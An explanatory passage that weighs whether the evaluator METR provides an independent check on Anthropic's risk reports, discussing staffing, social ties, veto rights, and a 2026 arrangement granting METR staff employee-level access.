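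*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no check at all. The essay came out in September, days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators such as METR inside AI companies. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The evidence on independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with connections like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

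Anthropic's policy rules out family members, partners and housemates, but doesn't mention friends or people who share an office. A review could therefore satisfy the policy but fall well short of the standard Gyges has in mind.

METR's record doesn't establish whether its reviews are independent. It found a miscounted answer, called one report's evidence inadequate and said that the public version of another understated what was happening, which suggests independence. But it also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk in October 2025, and again in March, May and November 2026. METR would have agreed if the risk was low, but it might also have agreed if it was reluctant to challenge a company it depended on. Disagreement about the overall conclusion would be much better evidence of independence, and METR hasn't yet disagreed in any of its reviews.

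The research organisation GovAI raises a different doubt in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rest largely on what the company reports about itself. A reviewer who starts from the company's document tends to discuss the risks that the company chose to include. METR has tried to avoid this by writing its own assessment of several developers at once, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies had no right to approve the report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements but added that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

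In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. In the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. McCandlish described this arrangement as separate from the work behind the November review. The arrangement removes the veto that applied to METR's reviews in May and October, but the evaluators still depend on Anthropic for access.
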